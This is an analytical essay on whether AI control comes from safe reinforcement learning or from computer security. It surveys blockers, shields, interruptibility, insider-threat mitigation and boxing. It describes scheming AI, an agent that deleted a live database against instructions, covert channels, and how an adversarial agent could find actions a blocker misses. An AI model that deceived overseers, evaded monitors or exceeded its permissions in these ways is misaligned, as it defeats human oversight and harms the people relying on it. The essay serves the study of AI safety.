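# Whether AI control descends from safe reinforcement learning or from computer security

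## What AI control is, and the two ancestries claimed for it

AI control is the effort to keep AI agents from doing serious harm even if they try to. An agent here is an AI system that takes actions, such as running commands or editing files, rather than only answering questions. Researchers at Redwood Research, a nonprofit, coined the term in December 2023, according to an explainer from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan has since recommended federal work on "AI control systems".

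Control differs from alignment, which means making an AI system not attempt harmful things in the first place. Suppose a software company asks a coding agent to speed up its website, which requires access to its database of customer orders. To align the agent, its developers train it not to delete the orders or copy them to an outsider. Control adds safeguards around the agent that don't depend on that training having worked. The company can let the agent read the database and propose changes, but require an engineer's approval before a change takes effect. It can also log every command and keep the backups somewhere the agent can't access.

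CSET describes a real case much like this example, in which an agent deleted a software company's live database despite explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. Those instructions were only text given to the agent. If the agent had lacked permission to delete the database, it could not have done so, whatever had gone wrong inside the model.

The speaker in the talk *AI Control* puts the difference in terms of probability. Call it scheming when an AI system deliberately works against its overseers and hides the fact. Then

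P(disaster through scheming) = P(scheming) × P(disaster | scheming)

Alignment tries to lower the chance that an agent is a schemer, while control tries to lower the chance that a schemer causes a disaster. Nobody knows the real numbers, but if the first chance were 10% and the second 50%, the risk would be 5%, and halving either would halve it. A model counts as "controlled" if things would probably turn out all right even if it were scheming. Control is attractive because people can test what an agent is able to do with the access it has, but they mostly can't test what training has done to its goals. In AXRP's *AI Control with Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt* (2024), a podcast interview with two Redwood researchers, the host Daniel Filan compares control to asking whether somebody can break through a wall, and suggests that alignment means thinking about how neural networks generalise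 and how they encode desires. Shlegeris accepts the comparison.

Other writers use the word "control" more loosely. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean monitoring a finished system and intervening where needed, often in a feedback loop. This is the engineering sense of the word, which covers thermostats as well as AI systems that work against their operators. *Position* (2026), a position paper on "controllability", presents a benchmark of 900 high-risk tasks that tests whether a safety signal can constrain, interrupt or override an agent. An agent passes by heeding the signal, so the test depends on the agent's cooperation and is closer to a test of alignment under the definitions used here.

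### Reinforcement learning in brief

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial and error, in which actions that lead to reward become more likely. At each step the agent is in some *state*, which for the coding agent is the contents of the files and the output of the last command. It takes an *action*, such as running another command. Now and then it receives a *reward*, a number that scores how well things went. The *policy* is the rule that links states to actions, usually written π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in state s. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward the agent can expect. To find out which actions lead to reward, the agent has to try some whose results it can't yet predict, which is called *exploration*.

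Developers now train the models behind coding agents at least partly by reinforcement learning. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for agents, briefly describes how the model gets tasks with checkable outcomes, such as writing a program that must pass a suite of tests, and earns reward for correct answers.

The method's averaging is one of two features that cause trouble when some mistakes are very bad. If an agent earns 1 point for each job it finishes and loses 1,000 points for wiping the database, it can do 100,000 jobs, wipe the database once, and still average about 0.99 points per job. A more careful agent that never wipes the database but gives up on 2% of its jobs, earning nothing for them, averages only 0.98. A bigger penalty would reverse the result in this example, but only if the disaster occurred during training. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail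 Risk in Neural Networks* raises the general worry that training for good average performance may not keep rare, severe failures under control.

The other feature is exploration. An agent that learns only from consequences can find out that an action is disastrous only by taking it. The obvious remedy is to let it fail in a simulation first, but the post *Online Learning 2* points out that this assumes the AI system can't escape the simulation. The caveat is interesting because it raises a worry about containment in a technical discussion of learning algorithms.

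### Security in brief

Security work starts from a threat model, which states who might attack, what they want, what they can do and what must be protected. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines threat modelling as finding the vulnerabilities in an AI system and anticipating how someone could exploit or misuse it. For the company with the coding agent, the list of possible attackers might include a hacker, a dishonest customer and a disgruntled engineer, and AI control adds the agent itself to that list.

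The basic tool is the permission, a right to read, change or run something. The system grants it to some people and programs but not others. Under the rule of least privilege, each person or program gets only the permissions its task needs. CSET's example is an agent that may propose changes to a company's code but can't make them permanent until a human reviews them.

An insider has legitimate access to a system's internals and might misuse it, while an outsider has no such access. Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, explains the practical difference in an essay, *Comparing risk from internally deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans*. Facebook treats its users as outsiders. Nothing a user types into a new post should let them read a stranger's private messages, and there are too many users for staff to watch, so code has to enforce the rule. Facebook's engineers need broad access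 to do their jobs, so the company relies on other people to check them. A colleague reviews their code, or several engineers have to approve a sensitive command. There are also fewer engineers than users, and the company can fire them.

An AI agent doesn't fit neatly as either an insider or an outsider. Shlegeris expects agents that do engineering work to need wide access, as insiders do, and to outnumber their overseers, as outsiders do. He says security staff at AI companies often seem to plan for agents as if they were outsiders, with small, locked-down systems for them to use, but he isn't sure that he is right and they are wrong.

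Several people with IT backgrounds disagreed in the comments. One argued that companies already limit what any single administrator can access, and that there is a natural boundary between the hardware that runs a model and the tools the model may use. Another objected to the framing because AI is a tool, like a script or a macro, and has no intentions of its own. The point about boundaries seems stronger, because a threat model only requires an estimate of what the agent could do with its access, not a theory of what the agent is, and the company partly decides how much access to give it.

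### The two claims

The case for safe reinforcement learning begins with the problem of exploration. Safe RL is research on keeping an RL agent from causing harm while it learns and afterwards. In this literature, a catastrophe is an outcome the overseer holds unacceptable under any circumstances, even once, so the agent can't be left to learn by causing one. Instead, a person watches the agent and stops each dangerous action before it takes effect, as people did for game-playing agents in a 2017 experiment by William Saunders and colleagues. Nobody can watch forever, so a classifier trained on the person's interventions takes over. This classifier is called a blocker, and its critical error is the false negative, a dangerous action that it lets through. On this view, the main parts of AI control were in place before it had its present name: an agent whose judgement nobody relies on, an overseer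 with a veto, and an automated substitute for scarce human attention. Safe RL also demanded near-perfect reliability. In AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler argues that a very intelligent system could cause irrecoverable catastrophes in a small number of actions, so it has to get things right every time or very nearly.

The case for computer security compares AI control to the way employers guard against disloyal staff. A bank or an intelligence agency has to give people access to things they could steal or wreck, and it can't reliably tell which of them would. So besides vetting them, it divides up permissions, requires second signatures, watches for odd behaviour and plans for the day when someone turns out to be disloyal. Steve Kelly, a retired FBI special agent, described much the same combination to control researchers in Kelly (2025), in *[Fireside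 Chat] Control & Computer Security*. In this comparison, the AI agent is the employee and alignment training is the vetting. CSET likewise says that control takes inspiration from the way organisations handle untrustworthy employees, and Shlegeris (2025), in *AI Control and Why AI Security People Should Care*, calls the mitigation of insider threats by far the most relevant single field. On this account, security contributes the assumption that an opponent is looking for weaknesses.

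That assumption changes how much protection we can expect from a blocker. If a blocker misses 1 dangerous action in 100, an agent that blunders into 100 dangerous actions at random will get about one past it. But that miss rate applies to a particular mixture of actions, and an adversary chooses its own mixture. An agent that has worked out which kind of action the blocker misses will take that kind, and may succeed at the first attempt.

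Practitioners don't seem to feel they must pick a side. *Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) uses two images to explain Google DeepMind's plans for its own internal agents: a driving instructor with dual controls, who trusts the student but can hit the brakes, and a rogue employee who already has access to the office. The instructor corresponds to the blocker and the employee to the insider. In Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026), Shah credited only security, saying "We borrow a lot from security" before adding that AI differs systematically from humans.

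### What "descends from" can mean

Some of the disagreement is probably about what "descends" means. Saying that AI control descends from an older field might mean that its founders learned the idea there. The evidence for that is what they had read, whom they cited, and where they had worked. For example, a footnote in *Online Learning 2* connects learning with catastrophes to "AI Control" through Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had written about both. The footnote is suggestive, but "AI control" has also been a name for the whole problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, so the shared phrase proves little.

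The claim might instead be that control researchers took their techniques from the older field. In that case, what the founders had read hardly matters. DeepMind's threat model builds on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the tactics that real attackers use, so it borrows from security even if nobody at Redwood had ever read the catalogue. A field can also borrow techniques after it has taken shape.

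The claim might instead be that the two problems have the same structure, so that a result about one becomes a result about the other once the terms are swapped. A biologist would call this resemblance rather than descent, since bats and birds both have wings but neither inherited them from the other. Yet people often seem to mean this when they say that AI control simply *is* insider-threat work, or simply *is* safe RL with a bigger model. This sense also matters most in practice, because a shared structure would justify applying a theorem or a failure rate from one field to the other.

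AI control could have taken its founding idea from one field and most of its methods from the other, while its central problem doesn't exactly match either field's. Shlegeris allows for some of this when he says that control won't entirely follow from security.

### Why it matters in practice

The choice between the two ancestries most immediately affects hiring. If control is safe RL, an AI company needs machine-learning researchers who can train better classifiers, whereas if it is security, the company needs people who have spent their careers assuming that a colleague might be a spy. Shlegeris was trying to recruit such security people in his talk.

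The two fields also test a blocker differently. Someone from safe RL will let the agent work, count the dangerous actions and report what fraction the blocker caught. A security specialist will distrust that number for the reason given above and ask for a red team, a group that plays the attacker and looks for what the blocker misses. The red team costs more, and its result depends on the skill of its members, who may be less inventive than the agent they stand in for.

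Shah and Flynn report on a prototype monitor that reviewed a million coding-agent tasks at Google. Most of the events it flagged came from agents misreading the request or being too eager to finish the job, with no adversarial intent. This gives some support to the comparison with safe reinforcement learning over the one with computer security, but the monitor's records would not include misbehaviour that agents successfully concealed. Security professionals also don't expect every insider to be malicious. One commenter on Shlegeris's essay noted that insiders cause accidental damage far more often than malicious damage, and that companies have long required second signatures to slow people down for that reason.

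A record full of accidents is roughly what we would expect whether AI control descends from safe reinforcement learning or from computer security. We could distinguish between the two by looking at cases where an agent runs into a barrier and then either stops or looks for a way around it.

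## What the founding texts say and whom they cite

People were writing about "AI control" years before Redwood gave the phrase its present meaning. In the mid-2010s, Paul Christiano ran a blog under that name, *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, and described its contents as speculations on the design of safe, efficient AI systems. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds work on risks from powerful technologies, supported the blog with a grant.

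Christiano (2016), in *AI "safety" vs "control" vs "alignment"*, ordered the three terms from broad to narrow. Safety covered every risk from AI, control meant getting AI systems to try to do the right thing rather than pursue the wrong one, and value alignment meant building systems that fit human preferences. Under the definitions used here, his "control" is alignment, because it concerns what an AI system tries to do. So a text from 2016 can be about "AI control" without covering how to guard against a system that has already gone wrong.

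Christiano's post on learning with catastrophes shows the change of labels. The Alignment Forum copy, which most people now read, describes the framework as relevant to "AI alignment", while the footnote in the bandit-learning post connects the same framework to "AI Control". The date on the Forum copy is misleading because the Forum republished the post only after William Saunders and colleagues ran their experiment with human overseers. Christiano first published it on 28 May 2016, about a year before that experiment.

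### Catastrophes without a blocker

Christiano's example of a catastrophe is a self-driving car that speeds up to 65 mph in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. In his model, an agent goes through a series of episodes, each of which produces a transcript of what the agent observed and did, along with a reward between 0 and 1. An oracle can judge whether any transcript is catastrophic. For a weak AI system, the oracle could be a quality-assurance analyst. If a real episode ends in catastrophe, the agent has failed, whatever its earlier rewards.

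The judge can't help while the agent is acting, because there is no time to wait for an analyst. But the judge can rule on imaginary episodes, so the agent can learn from those before it does anything real. With unlimited rulings, the procedure would be simple:

1. Search every possible environment for one in which the agent causes a catastrophe.
2. If there is one, add that transcript to the agent's training data with a reward of −1, and search again.
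3. When the search comes up empty, let the agent loose on a real episode.

Christiano notes that this process converges if the learning algorithm is any good. The first step is difficult, though, because the number of possible environments grows exponentially. He suggests replacing the search with an opponent, a second AI system that plays the environment and wins if it provokes the agent into a catastrophe. The two play practice games before each real episode, and if the opponent wins even once, the agent goes back to training. A companion post on red teams develops the idea, which Christiano thought had serious problems and wouldn't work on its own.

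This approach has no blocker. Once training ends, nothing checks the agent's actions before they take effect, so safety depends entirely on the training having worked, which AI control tries not to depend on. From a security specialist's point of view, the roles are also reversed, because the opponent attacks the agent to find out where it goes wrong, whereas in AI control the agent is the suspected attacker.

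Christiano did worry that a powerful AI system might do things that are catastrophic but look inoffensive to a human judge. He therefore wrote that the judge should be a team of humans and AI systems that is more competent than the system in training. That worry is much closer to modern control, though he raises it only in passing.

One commenter found a gap in Christiano's model, which assumes that some policy avoids catastrophe no matter what the environment does. If the judge looks only at outcomes and the environment can do anything, some environments will produce a disaster however the agent behaves. So either the environment has limits, or the judge has to look at the agent's actions and ask whether it could have known they would cause harm. The commenter thought that, on the second reading, the problem was no longer to prevent every catastrophe.

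"Red team" is a military and security term, but when Christiano worried about giving too little credit for the ideas in his red-teams post, he had machine-learning researchers in mind. In a comment on the bandit-learning post, he said that the red-teams post may have stretched the term and that it hadn't given enough credit to their work on adversarial training, a method in which developers train a model on inputs chosen to make it fail.

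The bandit-learning post is even further from security. It describes an idea from Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher. In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, a learner has to find the best of several options by trying them. If an option leads to disaster in one case out of a million, a learner that samples ordinary cases will need an enormous number of them to notice. Taylor suggests sampling from a guess about where the disasters are. If the guess is decent, the number of samples needed no longer grows sharply as disasters get rarer. The post treats that guess as a form of red teaming, so the red team here is a probability distribution rather than a human adversary such as a disgruntled employee.

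But people in this circle also wrote down at least one assumption that any security specialist would recognise. Taylor and colleagues (2016) wanted guarantees that after a certain period a system would make no significant mistakes. They considered a solution unsatisfactory in the long term if it depended on the system not knowing some discoverable fact or not thinking of some strategy. They cited Christiano to support the need for methods that keep working as systems get smarter.

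### The reference list of the 2017 experiment

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) defines a catastrophic action in almost the same way Christiano had defined a catastrophe. Its experiment put a human, and later a blocker, between the agent and its environment, an intermediary that Christiano's model lacks.

Their reference list has 29 entries, one of them a duplicate. Most are about reinforcement learning algorithms and the Atari games the agents played. The list also includes a survey of safe reinforcement learning, a paper on safe exploration, and the work by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues on adversarial examples, which are inputs that fool a classifier. Nothing on the list concerns access control, insider threats or how to secure a computer. The closest entry is a document from the US intelligence agencies about Russian activities in the 2016 election, which the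 paper cites for the spread of disinformation on Facebook.

Saunders and colleagues often use the word "adversarial" in the paper, but in its machine-learning sense. They call an agent adversarial when its random exploration happens to find actions that the blocker misjudges. The agent has no model of the blocker and is not trying to fool it.

On its face, this is good evidence that at least the blocker descends from safe RL. But the same list also omits both of Christiano's 2016 posts, though it includes three papers he co-wrote: a survey of concrete problems in AI safety, one on moving robots from simulation to the real world, and one on learning from human preferences. The paper cites a robotics paper by Bar Hilleli and Ran El-Yaniv for the decision to let the human supervisor say what counts as a catastrophe.

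I don't think anyone should conclude from this that the posts had no influence.

The definitions nearly match, the Future of Life Institute was funding both projects, and academic papers often don't cite the blog posts that influenced them. For the same reason, a missing citation to computer security is weak evidence that the field had no influence, though it's easier to explain why a paper would leave out two blog posts than why it would leave out a whole field.

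### From accidents to intentions

Redwood took up Christiano's problem in August 2021. In *Redwood Research's current project*, Shlegeris (2021) thanked Christiano for suggesting a project along these lines. The team was building a classifier to stop a language model from continuing a story in a way that injured somebody. The injuries stood in for catastrophes, and Shlegeris gave "kill everyone" and "deceive your creators" as examples of behaviour they might represent.

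He imagined that developers of some future system would have a slow but trustworthy test for such behaviour, perhaps a person who looks over each output. They would want a much faster classifier that never passes anything the slow test would fail. This setup is Christiano's judge with a classifier trained on the judge's rulings. Daniel Ziegler, who worked on the project, also traced its rationale to Christiano when he spoke to AXRP. Ziegler credited Christiano with dividing alignment into two parts, telling good actions from bad ones and avoiding catastrophes. Two participants named the same person, one of them while the work was still going on, which is strong evidence of intellectual descent.

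Running a generator and a classifier repeatedly is slow, so the team planned, as a second step, to train a single model to avoid what the classifier would reject. Under the definitions used here, that step moves the project from control to alignment, because a filter can work whatever the generator tends to write, while the safety of a retrained generator depends on what it has learned.

The most interesting part for the question of ancestry is a rule about what counted as a failure. In one story, priests were aiming deadly spells at a character named Fil, and the model's continuation ended "And they were successful." The classifier let this through. Shlegeris didn't count it as an egregious failure, because smaller language models that continued the story seemed not to realise that anything bad had happened to Fil. One justification he gave was that the project was about AI systems that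 do something bad intentionally, and not by accident. (He wasn't sure about this, and thought there was also a case for a classifier that turns down whatever it doesn't understand.)

The standard case in safe RL is an agent that causes a disaster because it doesn't know any better. Redwood had set that case aside two years before it began its work on control, while it was still working on a problem it got from Christiano. So the concern with deliberate harm, which looks like the distinctive contribution of computer security, had already appeared in the safe RL line.

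### How Redwood got to control

In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Shlegeris and Greenblatt give a long and rather unflattering history of Redwood's work between the classifier project and control. Near the end of 2021 Redwood moved many of its people to interpretability, the attempt to understand what happens inside a model. By December 2022 Shlegeris was wondering whether this made sense, and Redwood spent much of early 2023 looking for problems where access to a model's internals would beat simpler methods.

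For years Shlegeris had also been giving talks about what an AI company should do if it had to align a powerful system immediately with existing techniques. Then, in a meeting, the researcher Ajeya Cotra suggested spending the last 20 minutes on that question. Greenblatt kept working on it for two weeks, and then for about two months. He noticed that nearly all the promising methods the group could describe clearly had a common form. They prevented AI systems from doing something, detected it if they did, or relied on checks and balances.

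They generalised from there. Greenblatt recalls that it helped to state outright the assumption that the AI systems are conspiring against their developers. Shlegeris adds that people in AI safety had often been unclear about whether a technique was meant to keep an AI system from becoming misaligned or to work even if it was misaligned. The injury project is a decent example of a plan that contained both kinds of technique, with a filter in the first step and a retrained generator in the second.

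In this account, control comes from a planning exercise rather than from safe RL or computer security. There is still some continuity with safe RL in the people and the vocabulary. Shlegeris had worked on the injury classifier, and Greenblatt's early research at Redwood was on the theory of adversarial training. They still use the word "catastrophes" when they describe their first control experiments, though in one early version the catastrophe was a program running out of memory.

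The story may be unreliable. They recorded it around the middle of 2025, roughly two years after the events, and people are bad at remembering where their ideas came from. A 20-minute conversation also makes a better story than years of background reading. But Shlegeris had by then been pitching control to security specialists, so if security had been the source, he had every reason to think of it. His not mentioning it is weak evidence that security wasn't the source.

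Redwood Research says on its blog that it "introduced" the research area of AI control. That seems fair for control in its present sense, but Christiano had already used the name and described a good part of the problem.

### The search for a neighbouring field

Most of the evidence for the security ancestry comes from later. In a February 2025 talk, Shlegeris told an audience of security people that he had looked at many fields that seemed somewhat analogous to control. These included safety engineering, which deals with things like bridges and chemical plants, and adversarial risk analysis, which can help a coast guard schedule its patrols so that smugglers don't get past. He had also read about physical security, cryptography, and how to prevent and start coups. He then settled on insider-threat mitigation.

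The absence of safe RL from his list is weak evidence, because he was describing a search outside his own field, and AI safety researchers don't need to look outside theirs to find reinforcement learning. When he did the reading matters more, but he didn't say. He said that Redwood had been pushing control for the previous 18 months, which puts the start at around August 2023. The reading could have shaped the basic idea if he did it before then, but if he did it afterwards, he was looking for ideas similar to one he already had. His word "analogy" fits the second possibility a little better.

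The talk does borrow Kerckhoffs's principle from security. Under this rule of cryptography, a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Shlegeris repeated a version he attributed to the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, in which designers assume that the first unit of every device they build will go straight to the Kremlin. For AI control, this means assuming that the agent will be good at finding the flaws in its safeguards.

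Taylor and colleagues had also written something very similar in 2016, when they rejected solutions that rely on an AI system's ignorance. The same assumption appears in both alignment research and cryptography, and anyone who thinks carefully about a capable opponent will probably arrive at it. The resemblance is therefore weak evidence of who learned it from whom.

Shlegeris drew on reinforcement learning to explain why an AI system might turn against its developers. If the rewards in training are flawed, the system has an incentive to find and exploit the flaws. It also has an incentive to acquire more computing power, since most tasks are easier with more resources. He thought these habits might plausibly grow into the pursuit of long-term goals, but admitted that the evidence, including a paper he had helped write, wasn't strong. A bank doesn't need a theory of where embezzlers come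 from because it has already encountered some, but Shlegeris needed to explain why AI systems might become a threat, and computer security offered no such explanation.

He also limited the comparison, saying that control "will not entirely follow from security" because it wasn't clear that defences against human insiders or outside attackers would carry over to AI systems. Companies normally assume, for example, that they employ a few spies, not that 99% of their staff are spies. He was there to recruit, which gave him a good reason to describe control in his listeners' terms. The comparison may still be right, but he chose it for his audience a year and a half into the work, so it is poor evidence about where the work began.

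Google DeepMind's roadmap of July 2026 presents control as a form of insider threat prevention.

### Boxing and the confinement problem

Computer security had influenced AI safety earlier through the literature on "boxing", which means isolating a powerful AI system so that it can affect the world only in ways its operators allow. This literature took its central problem from a short note that the computer scientist Butler Lampson published in 1973.

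Lampson asked how a customer could run somebody else's program on private data and be sure that it wouldn't pass the data to the program's owner. Even a program that couldn't write files or send messages could hide information in the bill it produces for the customer. It could also speed up and slow down in a pattern, which another program on the same machine could detect as changes in the machine's performance. Lampson called this second kind of leak a covert channel, because nobody designed it to carry information.

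Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, applied Lampson's confinement problem to AI in a 2012 paper on "leakproofing" the singularity. He defined the AI confinement problem as the challenge of keeping an AI system in an environment from which it can't exchange unauthorised information with the outside, through either legitimate or covert channels. The definition uses Lampson's terms but replaces the untrusted program with an AI system. The main addition is that a sufficiently clever system might persuade its guards to release it.

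Boxing clearly descends from computer security, and it shares control's basic premise that the system may be hostile. Boxing and control differ in what people want the system to do. Lampson's program only has to return a result to the customer, and a boxed AI system typically just answers questions, but the coding agent from the website example has to change things. It could delete the customer orders with a permission the company gave it, without leaking any data or escaping its confinement. Confinement can limit what such an agent can reach, but somebody still has to decide what it may do with the access it needs.

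It is harder to say whether boxing influenced Redwood, because the founders don't mention it in their account of how control began. But Shlegeris says elsewhere in the podcast that in about 2010 he was reading LessWrong, a forum where people argued at length about boxing. He had probably met the idea of confining a hostile AI system more than a decade before he recommended insider-threat work.

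## The formal models of safe reinforcement learning

The theorems of safe RL might apply to AI control regardless of what the field's founders had read. Whether they do depends on the theorems' assumptions, which are easiest to see in the formulas.

Most of the theorems concern a *Markov decision process* (MDP), which consists of states, actions, a reward for each step, and the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state. One run from start to finish is called an episode.

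### A budget for harm

A *constrained* MDP gives each step a cost as well as a reward. Researchers usually cite Eitan Altman's work from 1999 for the idea, and they still use it. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the goal as

maximise E[R(τ)] subject to E[C(τ)] ≤ κ

Here τ is an episode, R(τ) is its total reward and C(τ) is its total cost. E is the average over the episodes the agent's policy would produce, and κ is the limit on the average cost.

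Suppose the coding agent from the website example incurs a cost of 1 in any episode in which it wipes the customer database, and 0 otherwise. The average cost is then the probability of a wipe. With κ = 0.01, an agent that wipes the database about 100 times in 10,000 episodes satisfies the constraint. If the episodes are independent, the chance that such an agent never wipes the database in 10,000 episodes is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

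An agent that maximises reward also has a reason to take as much risk as its limit allows. Suppose the limit is an average 1% chance per job of wiping the database. A careful job earns 1 point, while a shortcut earns 2 but wipes the database one time in ten. The best policy within the limit takes the shortcut on 10% of jobs, which earns an average of 1.1 points per job and brings the risk to exactly 1%.

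Some versions also discount the cost, so later harm counts for less. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) discounts it before taking the average. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a wipe at step 500 would count for less than 1% of a wipe at the start, which seems wrong for an agent that works for hours.

The obvious fix is to set κ to zero. Costs can't be negative, so the average is zero only if the probability of a wipe is zero, and the constraint becomes a ban. But then somebody has to know which policies satisfy it. Even 10,000 test episodes without a wipe would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a wipe rate of up to about 3 in 10,000. Nor can the agent find out by trial and error without risking a wipe. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) discusses two algorithms that are guaranteed to satisfy constraints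 the agent doesn't know at the start. Both require that the agent already has a strictly safe policy, that it observes the costs, and that somebody periodically resets it. A company can't meet the last requirement once it has lost its only copy of the orders.

### Shielding

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, replaced the budget with a rule. In their example, an agent opens and closes the inflow valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank while trying to learn how to save energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds.

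The developers write these requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must hold at every moment. They also supply an abstraction, which is a rough model of the environment. In this case, 1 to 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and 0 to 1 litre flows out. A program then treats the problem as a game against the environment. It works out the set W of states from which the system can obey the rules forever, whatever the environment does within the limits of the abstraction. In state g, after the observation l, the shield allows the actions

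{ a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W }

where δ gives the next state of the game.

In the tank example, the shield blocks the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. A level of 94 litres is still safe, but three seconds of inflow at 2 litres a second could raise it to 100. A checker that tests only the immediate effect of an action would not intervene this early.

A shield can offer the agent a list of safe actions, or it can wait for the agent's choice and replace it if it is unsafe. If it replaces the choice, the developers have to decide what the agent should learn from this. They can punish the agent for its proposal, but the final policy may still contain unsafe actions. Or they can give the proposal the reward that the replacement earned, but then the agent has no reason to stop proposing it. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield has to stay on after training in both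 cases. In an experiment by Saunders and colleagues, an agent playing Pong under a blocker that had learned from a human also kept attempting catastrophes, at a rate of about one every 80 episodes (0.012 per episode).

The shield's guarantee holds whether the agent is clumsy or malicious, because it doesn't depend on the agent's internal workings. This makes shielding closer to AI control than anything else in this literature.

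The shield guarantees safety only while the real environment behaves as the abstraction allows. The game counts any other behaviour as a win for the system, so the shield isn't designed to handle it. A burst pipe that delivers 3 litres a second, for example, voids the guarantee. This limitation is reasonable for the tank, but the coding agent's abstraction would have to cover everything each command might do, including a command that runs a program the agent has just written. I doubt that anyone could write such an abstraction without also banning most of the useful work.

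### Safe interruptibility

A stop button raises a different problem because the agent can learn from being stopped. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes inside or fetch boxes from outside. Fetching is more important, so it earns a larger reward. But it rains half the time, and then a human has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. The robot earns nothing on those trips, so it learns to stay indoors. This effect is unintended, and an agent with more options might learn to disable the button instead.

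They model an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy:

INT(π)(a | s) = θ·I(s)·π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θ·I(s))·π(a | s)

Here π is the agent's own policy and π_INT is the policy that takes over during an interruption, such as "stop moving". I(s) specifies whether an interruption is called for in state s, and θ is the probability that it then takes effect. An agent is *safely interruptible* if, despite the interruptions, it eventually learns what would be best if it were never interrupted again.

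Whether it does so depends on a detail of the learning algorithm. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that keep a table of values Q(s, a), each an estimate of the future reward after action a in state s. After each step, both move the old estimate part of the way towards a new target:

Q-learning: r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a_next)

In these formulas, r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state and γ discounts future rewards. Q-learning uses the best action available in the new state, whether or not the agent takes it. Sarsa uses the action the agent takes next. If the robot goes outside and the operator shuts it down, Sarsa's target includes the shutdown, so going outside looks worse. Q-learning's target still includes the box the robot could have fetched. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its update uses an action drawn from the agent's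 own policy instead of the one the operator forced on it.

Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted episodes from the training data instead would probably introduce a bias of its own.

Their proof for Q-learning and Sarsa requires that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it excludes irreversible mistakes, which are the best reason to have a stop button. It also requires that the button sometimes fails during learning, because otherwise the agent might never explore the states where people stop it. The chance θ may rise towards 1, but slowly. One schedule in the paper is θ = 1 − c/log t, where t counts the steps. With c = 1, about 7% of interruptions would still fail after a million steps. A smaller c makes the button more reliable and the exploration slower. (If the agent has finished learning, the problem disappears, and the operators can simply add the button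 to the finished policy.)

Orseau and Armstrong also left open whether the result extends to policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly instead of keeping a table of values. Developers mostly train language models with descendants of those methods. So we can't infer from this result whether a coding agent that reviewers often stop in training will learn to ignore the interruptions or to avoid the reviewers.

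### Asking for help

The models so far mostly leave out how an agent could learn what is dangerous without trying it. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, shows why this is impossible without outside information. Suppose action a earns 1 point each time, while action b leads to what Kosoy calls a trap, a state where the agent earns nothing forever. In a second possible world, the effects of a and b are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in can't tell the actions apart until it has tried one, and by then it may already be in the trap.

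Kosoy gives the agent one more action, which hands the decision to an advisor. The advisor must never enter a trap and must have at least a small chance of taking the best action. The agent keeps a list of hypotheses about the world and the advisor, and acts on one of them at a time. Before it takes an action, it checks whether the advisor might take the same action under every hypothesis still on the list. If not, it delegates to the advisor. The agent treats the advisor's habits as evidence of what is safe, so it never needs to see a disaster.

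The amount of this supervision the agent needs grows slowly with its planning horizon. If the horizon is 10,000 times longer, Kosoy's bound on the number of delegations grows only about tenfold, although the constants in the bound can be large. The proof covers only a finite number of states and hypotheses.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, drop the limit on states and let the world be almost anything computable. Their agent takes its most probable models of the world until they cover, say, 95% of its belief, and then follows the policy that does best in the worst of them:

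maximise over π the minimum over ν ∈ M of V(π, ν)

M is the set of models it takes seriously, and V(π, ν) is the expected reward of policy π if model ν is true. An agent this pessimistic rarely tries anything new, so it also has a mentor. It draws one guess about the mentor and one about the world, works out how well the mentor would do, and defers if that beats its own worst case by a random margin. (It also defers if its worst case is zero.)

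Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and that the chance of it deferring to the mentor goes to zero. They also prove that, for any event in a broad class, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the one to cause it for the first time. Nobody has to describe the event in advance, so the guarantee can cover failures that nobody has thought of. This is an impressive result, but the agent is an idealisation that no computer could run in general.

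Plaut, Zhu and Russell instead measure the chance of getting through the whole run without a catastrophe. If μ_t is the chance of avoiding one at step t, given that none has happened yet, the agent's shortfall against its mentor is

R = ∏ μ_t(mentor) − ∏ μ_t(agent)

Because this measure multiplies the probabilities of staying safe at each step, it is much stricter than an average. An agent that is 99.99% safe at each step has only about a 37% chance of staying safe for 10,000 steps.

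Their first result is that, in general, an agent whose questions become a vanishing fraction of its steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if its mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, where asking about one gives the agent no information about the others. An agent that rarely asks has to guess in most sections, and the small risks from each guess add up.

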